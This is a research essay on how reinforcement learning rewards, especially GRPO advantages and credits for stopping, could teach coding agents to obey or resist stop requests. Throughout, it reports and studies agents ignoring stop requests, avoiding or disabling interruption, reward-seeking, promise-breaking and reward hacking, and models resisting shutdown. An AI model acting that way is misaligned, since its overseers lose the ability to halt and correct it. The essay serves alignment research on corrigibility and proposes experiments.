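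With mean-only advantages, the average push in the same groups is $0.109\,(\kappa-0.8)$. It shrinks linearly as the credit $\kappa$ rises and reaches zero at $\kappa=0.8$, the expected reward for ignoring the request.

A credit above 1 would make obeying a stop request score higher than ignoring it in every such group, but it would also penalize agents that never received a request. If seven agents finish and the eighth stops for a credit of 1.01, GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.378 even though they finished the work. If requests arrive at random, these penalties are mostly noise. If an agent can prompt its user to request a stop, for instance by reporting a problem, the credit rewards it for doing so.

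### A small bonus that overwhelmed the task

The best experimental evidence on small extra rewards comes from Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The agents worked on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, where success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. If $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy at step $t$, the bonus for that step was

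$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),$$

with $\lambda=0.1$ in the main runs. The steps' bonuses add up to $\lambda$ times the last accuracy minus the first, so the total for an episode can't exceed 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

That bound gives no protection in a group where every episode fails. Let $C$ be the reward that all failures share, $s_i$ the sum of accuracy changes in episode $i$, and $p_i$ its penalties for invalid actions. The reward is $C+\lambda s_i-p_i$, and the advantage is

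$$\hat A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)-(p_i-\bar p)}{\sigma+\epsilon}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward, $\sigma_s$ that of the $s_i$, and $\epsilon$ the small constant. The task reward drops out because it is the same for everyone, and $\lambda$ cancels because it multiplies both the differences and their spread.

The proof assumes that every episode in the group fails with the same task reward, and that the variation in the bonus is much larger than both $\epsilon$ and the variation in the invalid-action penalties. If the penalties vary much more than the bonus, they determine the advantages instead, again regardless of $\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ changes the balance between the two only when they vary by similar amounts. When the bonus stops varying, it no longer affects the advantages.

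An interruption penalty meets the conditions in the group with seven broken patches because nothing else in that group varies. The penalty's size takes the place of $\lambda$ and cancels in the same way.

Wang tested the prediction on a 4-billion-parameter model with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in all-failure groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend across the tenfold range. They could get this large because the program normalized over up to 200 individual steps in a group instead of four whole episodes. Success rates over the last six checks of training averaged 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%, compared with 49.5% for GRPO without the bonus.

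In the main run, success rose to 34.4%, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By the end, the agent predicted its observations perfectly and used all 50 steps of every episode, but completed no tasks. A replay of a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent showed how this happened. It visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made fewer invalid actions than the healthy agent. The collapse reinforced itself because each lost success produced more all-failure groups, in which the bonus alone determined the update.

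Removing only the division by the standard deviation from the start of training, while keeping the bonus, gave 51.6%. The same mean-only training without a bonus gave 52.6%, so the bonus had no measurable benefit even when it did no harm. Switching to mean-only advantages after the collapse didn't help. An agent that switched 70 steps after its first check with zero success solved no tasks in the checks over the next 50 steps.

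Results from other methods support this explanation. GiGPO, which also divides by a standard deviation within the group, collapsed. PPO, the leave-one-out baseline and REINFORCE++, which rescales over the whole batch, did not collapse with the same bonus.

The algebra is more likely than the collapse to carry over to interruption penalties. The prediction bonus varied at nearly every step of every episode, while an interruption may affect one episode in fifty. Most of the runs also used a single random seed and one family of models. In a further control, Wang replaced the bonus with random rewards of equal variance, which the agent couldn't influence. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent never became stuck at zero. A penalty on random crashes would similarly add amplified noise, whereas the model can learn to avoid a penalty on obeying stop requests by disobeying them.

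### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose to normalize the task reward and each extra reward separately within the group, add the results, and rescale them across the batch. This preserves more distinctions between episodes, but in any group where only some episodes receive the interruption penalty, a small penalty has the same effect as a large one. In the group with six successes, one broken patch and one interruption, the interrupted episode gets −1.732 from the task reward and −2.646 from the interruption penalty, whether that penalty is 0.01 or 1. To keep the penalty mild, a designer has to weight its normalized advantage. A weight of 0.1 would reduce its contribution to −0.265.

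In their tool-calling experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored higher on both correct calls and correct format than with GRPO. With mean-only training, correctness improved as much, but the model didn't learn the format. Their results therefore support dropping the division less strongly than Wang's do. Wang also tried separate normalization with a cap on the bonus's contribution. Training didn't collapse, but in a test on 140 tasks, two runs succeeded on 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for GRPO without the bonus on the same seeds.

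An extra reward can also depend on the main one. Liu and colleagues recommend giving an easy reward only when the episode meets a threshold on a harder one. A credit for stopping could likewise depend on the state of the work the agent leaves, such as whether the payment module still compiles. This could teach the agent to leave its work in a good state, which masking can't do.

### Filtering on correctness or on total reward

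Dynamic sampling needs a number to decide whether a group is uniform, and with an extra reward there are two candidates. The program can compare only the task scores, as verl's example configuration does, or it can compare the total rewards. If obeying a stop request counts as an unfinished task, the two filters treat groups of eight as follows:

| Group | Filter on correctness | Filter on total reward |
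|---|---|---|
| Seven fail, one is interrupted and penalized | Discards | Keeps |
| Seven obey for a credit, one ignores the request and fails | Discards | Keeps |
| Seven obey for a credit below 1, one ignores the request and finishes | Keeps | Keeps |
| All eight obey for the same credit | Discards | Discards |

If none of a group's eight episodes finishes the task, all eight task scores are 0, so a filter on correctness drops the group and any interruption penalty in it has no effect. A filter on total reward keeps the group if one episode was penalized for interruption, and GRPO then gives that episode an advantage of −2.646, whatever the size of the penalty.

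For a credit below 1, filtering on correctness instead of total reward can cancel the whole benefit. Among groups with one agent that ignores the request, such a credit helps only when that agent fails, and a filter on correctness discards exactly those groups. It keeps the groups in which the agent succeeds, where the credit has no effect on the advantages. A filter on total reward keeps the groups in which the agent fails, so the average push before refilling the batch stays at −0.198 instead of returning to −0.265.

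On the other hand, discarding all-failure groups protects against a harmful extra reward. One of Wang's runs kept GRPO's scaling but dropped every group in which all the episodes failed. The agent avoided the collapse and finished at 39.6%, about ten points below training without the prediction bonus. The rule removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step, which may explain part of the shortfall. A filter on total reward would have kept most of these groups, because the bonuses differed between episodes. This evidence is indirect, since the run involved no interruptions and didn't compare the two filters.

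With either filter, a credit has no effect when every sibling in a group stops. Every advantage in that group is 0, even with a credit of 2. This happens in 92% of groups when the model obeys 99% of requests. The credit takes effect again when some agents ignore the request, so it can restore lost obedience but can't strengthen obedience in advance. It also has no effect on a model that never obeys, because no episode earns it.

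### An interrupted episode with its siblings' average

A designer who wants neither to reward nor to punish an interruption can set its credit so that the advantage is zero. By the sign rule, this neutral credit must equal the mean reward of the uninterrupted siblings.

Suppose four agents finish, two break a test, and interruptions end the other two. The uninterrupted agents average a reward of 2/3, so each interrupted episode receives that reward. The group mean stays at 2/3, which gives the interrupted episodes an advantage of 0. GRPO gives each success +0.816 and each failure −1.633. These are the advantages under full exclusion multiplied by $\sqrt{8/6}$, because the two interrupted episodes enlarge the group without adding to the sum of squared deviations, which lowers the standard deviation. If advantages are computed by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation,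 both methods give the uninterrupted episodes the same advantages.

Neutral credit therefore shares the loophole of full exclusion, which favours interruption for an agent that is doing worse than its siblings.

If only one episode in the group is uninterrupted, every interrupted episode receives that episode's reward, so all the advantages are zero. If all eight are interrupted, there is no average to use. Under GRPO, any default reward works as long as every episode gets the same one, because equal rewards give no update. With a baseline from outside the group, the choice of default matters, and a default of 0 would bring the penalty back.

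### Rewards that depend on other episodes

Neutral credit makes one episode's reward depend on the results of others, and the usual argument for subtracting a group mean assumes that it doesn't. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens in that case for mean-only advantages. The average update follows the gradient of each episode's own reward plus $\alpha$ times its effect on its siblings' rewards, where

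$$\alpha=-\frac{1}{G-1}.$$

An update that maximised the group's average reward would have $\alpha=+1$. GRPO thus penalises an episode for helping a sibling. The theorem assumes that the episodes are independent samples from the same policy and that the reward treats siblings alike.

Their experiments show that the difference can be large. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce how people in different countries answer survey questions, with a reward that discouraged repeating a sibling's answer. With two answers per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, as the model collapsed onto the majority answer. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, lowered it to 0.08.

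Under neutral credit, an agent that finishes raises the credit of its interrupted siblings, and GRPO counts this against it. The effect turns out to be harmless. If $n$ agents are uninterrupted, the interrupted ones contribute nothing to the update and the rest contribute $(n-1)\,\nabla p$ on average, where $p$ is again the probability of success without an interruption. Averaging over $n$ gives a total of

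$$\left[G(1-i)-1+i^G\right]\nabla p,$$

where $i$ is the probability of interruption. There is no term in $\nabla i$, so the average update contains no direct incentive to avoid or seek interruption. The dependence between rewards only shortens the step. With eight episodes, the bracket falls from 7 without interruptions to 6.2 when 10% of episodes are interrupted.

Team-GRPO, the corrected method, can be worse than GRPO here. Suppose all eight agents receive a stop request, and the program gives each a reward of 0 if all are interrupted. If one agent ignores the request and finishes, it gets a reward of 1, and the seven that stopped each get a neutral credit of 1. The group's total rises from 0 to 8. Because the eight rewards are equal, GRPO gives every agent an advantage of 0, while Team-GRPO gives +8 to the agent that ignored the request and 0 to the others.

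The default of 0 causes this problem. If the usual success rate is 0.8 and the program uses 0.8 as the default, Team-GRPO gives an agent that ignores the request +1.6 when it finishes and −6.4 when it fails. With an 80% chance of finishing, these average to zero. A program that pairs neutral credit with an estimator that values the group's total therefore needs a good estimate of success for unanimous stops, while GRPO does not.

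### Paying what the agent would have earned

Stuart Armstrong's older idea of utility indifference sets the credit separately for each agent. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) defines it as giving an agent that shuts down the reward it would have expected if it hadn't. An agent with a 95% chance of finishing would get 0.95 for shutting down, and one with a 50% chance would get 0.5, whereas neutral credit gives each the average reward of its siblings.

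This difference closes the loophole, so a struggling agent can no longer avoid the expected penalty for its earlier work by stopping. If the siblings succeed 80% of the time and advantages are mean-only, an agent with a 95% chance of success expects an advantage of about +0.13 whether it obeys or continues, and an agent with a 50% chance expects about −0.26 either way.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can upset this balance. Suppose all seven siblings finish, and the agent with a 95% chance of finishing obeys for a credit of 0.95. The group has two reward values and the credit is the lower one, so the agent's advantage is −2.646. If it had continued, its advantage would have been 0 if it finished and −2.646 if it failed, which averages −0.13. With mean-only advantages, both choices average −0.044. So a credit that is fair in expectation can still train a model to ignore requests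 when advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

Someone also has to estimate the chance of success. A critic already does this when a time limit cuts an episode off, in a step called bootstrapping. Using the same calculation for a stop request gives a form of utility indifference, as long as the critic predicts what would have happened without the request. If the critic has trained on obeyed requests that scored 0, its prediction falls towards 0 and the credit disappears. GRPO has no critic, so it would need a separate predictor or several continuations sampled from the point of interruption.

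When the program makes the estimate also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a version that estimates the agent's expected reward once it has reached the state with the shutdown button, and gives it that amount. The agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button. Similarly, a coding agent that receives messages through a tool could avoid checking them if interruptions lowered its chance of finishing.

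Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the general difficulty with a robot at a concert. The robot is meant to give wristbands only to adults at the door, but it later earns rewards for selling drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. They call an event unriggable if the agent's behaviour can't change the event's expected probability. One of their remedies replaces the actual event with a hypothetical one, such as whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification.

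A training program can make stop requests unriggable more simply by drawing the time of each request at random before the episode starts. The agent can then decide only how to respond. If a simulated user instead sends a request after seeing poor work, the agent can influence whether the request comes, and any credit larger than the reward it otherwise expects would encourage poor work.

A correct credit makes an agent indifferent to interruption, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to protect the shutdown process. *Human Control* (2023) notes that indifferent agents need not preserve equipment used only during shutdown, make sure they receive the right instruction, or avoid creating other agents that resist it. For example, an agent that earns the same whether or not it is halted loses nothing by deleting the script that handles halts. A variant called causal indifference, which evaluates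 the agent as if someone had set the instruction from outside, does give it a reason to prepare for shutdown.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) illustrates another side effect with a simulated car factory. The corrected agent knows exactly when someone will press its button, but until then it acts as if nobody ever will, so it invests in improvements it never uses. Similarly, a coding agent with perfect compensation might start a long database migration minutes before a halt it knew was coming.

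### Speech models rewarded for stopping

Researchers already reward full-duplex speech models for stopping when interrupted. These models listen while they talk, so a user can speak over them. The model should stop if the user says "Wait, what about the price?" but keep talking if the user says "uh-huh", which only signals attention and which linguists call a backchannel.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, trained four open models on this distinction. The reward was high if the model stopped within two seconds of a real interruption, or if it kept talking for two seconds through a backchannel. No task reward competed with stopping, so the order of the rewards was right in every group. With groups of 16, GRPO nevertheless produced mixed results. The table gives the share of interruptions and of backchannels after which each model stopped:

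| Model | Before training | GRPO | Window likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lychee-FD | 85.3% / 50.5% | 61.3% / 0.3% | 95.9% / 12.8% |
| MiniCPM-o | 16.5% / about 10% | 92.1% / 34.7% | 81.3% / 0.3% |
| BayLing | 76.0% / 79.5% | 4.9% / 4.7% | 95.7% / 22.4% |
| Freeze-Omni | about 12% / 37.6% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 26.0% / 9.1% |

GRPO mostly changed how readily a model stopped, making MiniCPM-o stop more readily and the other three less. Two models hardly ever stopped after training, although the reward favoured stopping after every real interruption. Hu and colleagues give three reasons.

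For Lychee-FD, all the usable episodes in the group agreed in 72% of the training examples. These examples gave no update, even when every episode was wrong.

GRPO's updates were also largest on examples where the model was unsure, whichever response was correct. The sum of these updates over interruptions and backchannels can make a model stop more or less often without helping it tell the two apart. This explanation correctly predicted the direction of the change for Lychee-FD but not for Freeze-Omni.

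The last reason is that GRPO gave every decision in the episode the same credit. Only 15% to 47% of the decisions that received credit fell inside the two-second window. After training, Lychee-FD started talking again in every test where the user asked one question and then stayed silent for 100 seconds. Restricting the credit to decisions made while the model was speaking removed this behaviour, but the model still stopped less readily than before training.

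Their alternative, window likelihood, computes the chance of stopping from the model's own probabilities instead of estimating it from a group. If the model stops with probability $p_k$ at its $k$-th decision inside the window, given that it hasn't stopped earlier, its overall chance of stopping is

$$S=1-\prod_k(1-p_k).$$

Training then maximises $\log S$ after an interruption and $\log(1-S)$ after a backchannel. For a single decision, the push towards stopping after an interruption is proportional to $1-S$, compared with $\sqrt{S(1-S)}$ for GRPO with large groups. At $S=0.01$ these factors are 0.99 and 0.10, so window likelihood still pushes strongly towards stopping when the model almost never stops.

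It reduced both kinds of error on all four models, but the comparison favours it in several ways. It used 8 to 16 times as many distinct examples as GRPO and included extra terms for the timing of speech. Hu and colleagues also reused its learning rate for GRPO without tuning, and ran each GRPO configuration only once. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from computing the probability.

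Text agents would need some changes to use the method. A speech model makes a few explicit decisions about stopping, while a coding agent can agree to stop in many ways and then carry on editing. A dedicated stop command would give the program a probability it could read directly. The agent would also need the equivalent of backchannels, such as a message asking it to stop running the slow tests but finish the patch. If every message containing the word "stop" earned a credit for halting, the model could learn to halt whenever the word appeared.

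## Whether the penalty teaches models to resist interruption

A GRPO update can push a model away from obeying a stop request, but it doesn't follow that trained models resist interruption. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Training contains interruptions.
2. The model can influence or ignore them.
3. An interrupted episode scores lower than a finished one.
4. Groups are mixed often enough for that difference to change the model.
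5. What the model learns carries over to settings outside training.

No single kind of interruption has good evidence for all five. Crashes are common in training, but the model usually can't influence them. Models learn to avoid time and token limits, but mostly by finishing sooner, which is not resistance. A model can refuse a stop request, but such requests seldom appear in published agent-training recipes.

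### Stop requests are hard to find in training data

SWE-Master's list of reasons an episode can end doesn't include an instruction to halt. The full-duplex speech models were trained on spoken interruptions, but their reward favoured stopping.

If training never includes a stop request, the reward can't act directly on the model's reply to one. It could still act indirectly, because the same parameters produce all of the model's behaviour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how training changes traits that the reward doesn't target. Let $z(\tau)$ measure how strongly episode $\tau$ shows a trait, and let $\omega(\tau)$ be the episode's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, so the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

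$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega z]-\mathbb{E}[z]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,z).$$

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, without the term for traits that change in transmission. A trait spreads if it is more common in the episodes that training makes more likely, even if it contributed nothing to the reward.

A coding agent could learn in this way to put off reading its messages. Suppose it finishes 80% of its tasks, and it puts off reading messages in 35% of the finished episodes and 10% of the unfinished ones, or 30% overall. An update that makes every finished episode 5% more likely must make the unfinished ones 20% less likely, which raises the overall rate to 31%. If this continued over many updates, the agent would read stop requests later and later, although it had never received one in training.

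Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that correlated with quality but didn't affect the reward. Under GRPO, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait could not spread if none of the available answers had it.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right ranged from 10% to 90% across training conditions. They measured sycophancy on 512 other questions as how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong answer. Estimates from the equation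 closely matched the measured changes.

That match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the equation is true by definition for any trait that can be read from the transcript. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the updated model, so the equation can only account for a change after it has happened. A developer can't use it to predict whether training on ordinary coding tasks will make an agent worse at obeying stop requests, because that depends on how the model generalizes from one kind of prompt to another.

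### Learning to avoid a halt

There is better evidence that models learn to avoid interruptions they can influence. The model in He and colleagues' unmasked run soon learned to stay within its length limit, and the gridworld agent A2C learned to press the button that disabled its interruption. Neither reward contained a term for avoiding interruption.

Developers often want shorter answers, and a model's habit of writing them gives little reason to expect it to ignore a person who asks it to stop. The length-limit result shows that zero rewards can make a kind of interruption rarer, but not that the model acquires a general aversion to being interrupted.

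An agent can resist a stop request simply by carrying on, if the training program lets the episode continue. If the program closes the agent's tools immediately after sending the message, refusing has no effect on the outcome. The zero reward can then change only what the agent learns to do before the request, such as how soon it checks its messages or whether it does something that prompts the request. To find out whether the agent can resist, a developer therefore needs to check what the program does after it delivers the message.

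### Graders that read the conversation

A test suite gives a zero to an agent that stops when the user asks, because the patch is unfinished. One could object that the request to stop changed the task, so a grader that reads the whole conversation could reasonably give the agent full marks for stopping. A model trained with that grader would have no incentive to continue.

This is a good objection to the claim that reinforcement learning in general penalises obedience, but it doesn't apply when the grader only runs tests, as is usual for coding agents. The size of the incentive also depends on the reward the agent would get by continuing. If obeying earns zero, the average incentive to ignore the request is proportional to the chance of finishing the task after ignoring it, so it is one sixteenth as strong at a 5% chance as at 80%. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for capable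 agents on tasks with automatic graders.

### A model that almost never refuses

The penalty also arises only when some agents in a group obey the stop request and others refuse. Suppose a model obeys 9,999 of every 10,000 stop requests and always finishes the task when it disobeys. If all eight agents in a group receive the request, only 0.08% of groups will contain both responses. In a run with 1,000 such groups, there is a 45% chance that none will, in which case the rewards never affect obedience.

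Sending the request to only one agent makes mixed groups common, but the average push per request stays about as weak. A model that obeys nearly every request at the start could therefore change very little over a long training run.

The direct penalty matters more if something else has already made the model less obedient. Hitchhiking could do this, and so could ordinary training on persistence. For example, an agent that learns to treat error messages as obstacles to work around might then treat a user's message the same way. Once refusals appear in a few per cent of episodes, GRPO can reinforce the successful ones, and the model becomes less obedient more quickly.

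### A habit or a strategy

Even if all of this happens in training, the model could learn several things from it, such as a narrow habit like continuing to edit code after a particular kind of message, or a general strategy of doing whatever the grader will score highly. Both earn the same reward in training, but only the general strategy gives the model a reason to ignore a stop request in an unfamiliar setting.

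*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes such patterns as competing for influence over the model's behaviour. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that get reinforced. Which pattern wins also depends on how likely each one was before training, much as a Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior. Reward alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model ends up with the narrow habit or the general strategy.

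In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for the general strategy, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

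They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows which authority the model follows. Describing only one authority's preference hadn't worked in early trials, because models inferred that the other authorities would agree.

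Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version consistently followed the authority it had been trained to please.

They then studied checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities without safety training. Some tests concerned harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact list comprehension. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. Preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints probably weren't just better at absorbing the documents.

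Another test made the agent choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a task:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Fine-tuning on either set of documents lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate of broken promises. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient whichever preference they described. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

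Training on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the tests to get a high score) had a similar effect. It raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

If a reward-seeking model learned from ordinary coding tasks that graders score only finished work, it might ignore the first stop request it ever received. This resistance wouldn't require any interruptions in training, so most of the five premises would be unnecessary. The resistance would also depend on what the model believed about its grader. The later o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, and a reward-seeking agent might obey every stop request in a test that seemed to reward obedience.

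Applying the promise result to interruption is still a guess. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of environment they tested, and the o3 run had no safety training, unlike a released model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) also failed to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reward-seeking isn't an automatic consequence of this type of training.

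### Varied training and general strategies

The variety of training tasks may explain why some runs produce reward-seeking and others don't. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

A run with 100,000 episodes split evenly across 10 environments has 10,000 episodes in which to reinforce a habit that is useful in only one of them. If the same run is spread over 1,000 environments, it has only 100 episodes for each such habit, but all 100,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere.

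In the mathematical toy model behind the hypothesis, reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently diverse training even if it was very unlikely at the start. The less likely it was, the more diverse the training must be. The boundary beyond which reward-seeking dominates is close to a straight line on a log-log plot of initial probability and diversity.

Checking this in real training runs would require a way to measure what makes a trait spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models.

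If the diversity hypothesis is right, adding stop requests to more kinds of task could have opposite effects depending on the reward. If obeying scores zero in every task, variety would favour a general policy of finishing the task despite stop requests. If obeying is rewarded in every task, variety would favour either general obedience or reward-seeking that happens to produce obedience, and the training reward couldn't be used to distinguish them. These predictions extrapolate from a toy model and are not based on measurements of how obedience to stop requests changes.

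### Training against a preference for longer episodes

Another approach leaves the reward for interruption alone and tries to remove the preference that would motivate resistance. Thornley and co-authors (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent goes through the same environment many times in a row and can choose, for example, whether to delay its shutdown. The reward for the $i$-th attempt is

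$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/K}\;\frac{C}{M},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number below 1, $n$ is how many earlier attempts had the same length, and $K$ is how many lengths are available. $C$ is what the agent collected, and $M$ is the most it could have collected in an attempt of that length.

With two episode lengths and $\lambda=0.9$, after an agent has chosen the long episode nine times in a row, DReST multiplies its next reward by 0.62 if it chooses long again and by 1.61 if it chooses short. The best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at either length. In simple gridworlds, agents trained with DReST learned to do roughly this, while agents trained with an ordinary reward settled on one length.

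An agent that chooses at random between longer and shorter episodes could still interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Thornley argues on theoretical grounds that an agent with no preference between the two won't give anything up to make either more likely. Later work by Thornley and co-authors extended DReST training to deep reinforcement learning agents and language models. In tests where a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened, the training made it less willing to do so. This is encouraging evidence that the training affects behavior it didn't target, since the reward had targeted only the choice between lengths.

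Replacing the zero with a credit leaves an agent indifferent to stopping only if the credit matches what the agent would have earned by continuing, which has to be estimated. DReST doesn't need that estimate. It uses $C/M$ to score each episode against the best possible result at that episode's length, and its discount depends only on which lengths the agent chose before. But DReST doesn't teach an agent to obey, because an agent that is indifferent between stopping and continuing still needs some other reason to stop when its user asks.

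### Shutdown failures and unclear instructions

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) observed that some language models failed to allow a shutdown while their tasks were unfinished. Training that rewards only completion could explain this behavior, but so could other causes.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that the models that resisted shutdown were trying to follow their instructions but misjudged which one mattered more. The models had been told to complete the task and also to allow shutdown, and it wasn't clear which took priority. When the researchers made it explicit that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared.

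The two explanations can both be true. If an agent has two conflicting instructions and no stated priority, training that rewards only finished tasks could make it more likely to choose finishing. A clear instruction might then override that tendency without removing it. The effect of clarification is therefore strong evidence against a fixed drive for self-preservation, but little evidence of where the model's default came from. Neither study varied the training reward, so they don't show whether a different reward would have produced a different default.

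### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains matched language models that differ only in the reward for interruption. The gridworld experiments come closest in spirit, but they involve no language and no written requests. The following comparison would isolate the effect, starting every version from the same model:

| Version | Interruption in 10% of episodes | Reward for the interrupted episode |
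|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Stop request that the agent can ignore | 0 if it obeys |
| Compensated | The same stop request | Estimated reward from continuing, if it obeys |
| Forced halt | Program ends the episode without warning | 0 |
| Control | None | – |

The tasks, group size and number of updates should be the same in every version. The program should draw the time of each interruption before the episode begins, so that the agent can't cause it. Advantages that only subtract the group mean would be better than GRPO's, because dividing by the standard deviation can turn fair compensation into a penalty.

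The important comparison is between the zero-reward and compensated versions, which receive identical requests and differ only in the reward for obeying. If both become less obedient than the control, the cause is probably something other than the zero reward, such as repeated exposure to mid-task requests. If the forced-halt version also becomes less obedient, the model's control over the interruption can't be the whole explanation.

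The starting model should refuse some requests, perhaps one in ten. If it obeys almost perfectly, finding no change could mean either that the penalty is harmless or that the model refused too rarely to be rewarded for it. Repeating the experiment with a more obedient starting model would show how much the result depends on the initial refusal rate.

The penalty's push toward ignoring the request is proportional to the chance of success after ignoring it, so the push should initially be four times as strong on tasks the agent would finish 80% of the time as on tasks it would finish 20% of the time. There would be no particular reason to expect that pattern if the cause were a general decline in following instructions from too much training on code.

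After training, researchers should test separately whether any resistance carries over to new situations. They could begin with the same request on new coding tasks, then change its wording, deliver it through another channel and move to work other than coding. Each test should have one version that states which instruction takes priority and one that doesn't. If the zero-reward model resists more than the compensated one only when the priority is unclear, training has changed how it resolves ambiguity. If it also resists when told plainly that stopping comes first, the problem is more serious. Researchers could then use Højmark and colleagues' method to test whether the resistance depends on what the model believes its grader rewards.

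About 770 test episodes per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant fall in obedience from 99% to 97%. Training takes more compute than testing, because two runs of the same recipe can turn out differently, so each version needs several runs with matched random seeds. Soubki and colleagues used three seeds per condition and 100 updates of a very small model in their sycophancy experiment, which suggests that an academic group could run a first version of this comparison.
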